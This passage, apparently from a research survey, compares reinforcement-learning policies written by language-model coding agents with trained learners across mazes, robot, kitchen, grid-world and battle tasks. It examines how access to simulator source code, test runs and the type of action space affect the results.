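The programs did worst where the task required precise continuous movement. In another set of tests, the coding agent had the source code and recorded data but could not try out its programs. The programs averaged 177 on simple mazes, compared with 62 for the best trained method, and 90 on kitchen tasks, compared with 54. But they averaged 60 on running robots, compared with 81, and 17 on robot-hand tasks, compared with 35.

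Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found the same weakness with another model, Gemini 3 Pro. Their method gives the model code for the states, actions and reward, but not for the transitions. In each round the model writes ten policies, then receives the best one along with its results. The method matched or beat the best trained agent in 15 of 19 environments, although in two of the 19 neither approach solved the task. It did worse on simulated robots that need a separate torque for each joint. On all four tasks with a robot arm, where an action moves the hand by a chosen amount, it needed less experience than the trained agent. Whether a written policy is good enough can therefore depend on the action space.

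### How much the source code adds

Access to the source code gives a program's author information that ordinary learners don't have. A coding agent that could read the code of the ten-choice lock would find the right choices and open the lock on the first attempt. Sparse reward would not hinder it, because it would not need the reward to find the answer. Without the source code, the agent could still write a program that remembers failed choices.

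When Zhang and colleagues removed the shaping rewards from their tasks, the model-free learners never won a battle or opened the door. The programs' success rates stayed almost the same, except in the battle of 8 against 9, where the win rate fell from 85% to 56%.

But much of the programs' success did not depend on the source code. With test runs available, the agent that could read the code did better than the one that could not on eight of the 16 tasks, worse on three and equally well on five. These are well-known public tasks, so the model may have learned their rules in training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that one policy reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so they replaced the maze. They also tested the model on newly generated grid worlds, where it could not know the layout or the effects of moves in advance. Its knowledge of good methods still helped there,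 as it wrote policies that estimated those effects from earlier attempts and then planned a route.

Access to the source code helped the coding agent much more when it could not test its programs. On kitchen tasks with few complete demonstrations, the robot finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes with the source code and 3% without it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had completed something, but only the source code specified which object had to be where.

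### When learning has nothing left to add

Learning can't improve a program that is already optimal. The clearest candidates for such programs come from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. The coding agent had the source code but no demonstrations and no test runs, and its programs succeeded in every test episode on all six tasks. After 100 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, but learning could raise the success rate only slightly.

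Learning may still make a program faster when it already succeeds every time. In a MiniGrid task with four rooms, programs written with and without the source code always succeeded, but those written with it took 28.4 steps on average, compared with 34.4 for those written without it. The faster program used the fact that each inner wall has exactly one opening to infer where the other walls were. A learner that started from the slower program could have improved its return if the reward favoured shorter routes.

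Writing the program can also involve much trial and error. On Bipedal Walker, the coding agent used 84% as many steps as the model-free learner. After the robot fell, the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 and tried again. This is a form of learning that adjusts code instead of a network's weights. Step counts also leave out the cost of running the language model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge should count.

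Programs that fall short are natural starting points for the methods in earlier sections. A learner could add a correction to a written gait for a running robot, or use a battle plan that wins 85% of the time to guide its exploration. Zhang and colleagues suggest training from such programs but did not test it. CAMEL comes closest to doing so, though its programs are much weaker.

A simulator's source code may also differ from the real system, and a program can depend on details that change. In MiniGrid, reducing the agent's view from seven squares across to five cut the DoorKey program's success rate from 100% to zero. The coding agent restored it to 100% with one revision and no new test runs. The same approach failed in the battle of 8 against 9 when each unit's sight range fell from nine to five. The original program won 4% of battles and the revised one 2%, while a team trained with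 the shorter range won 95%.
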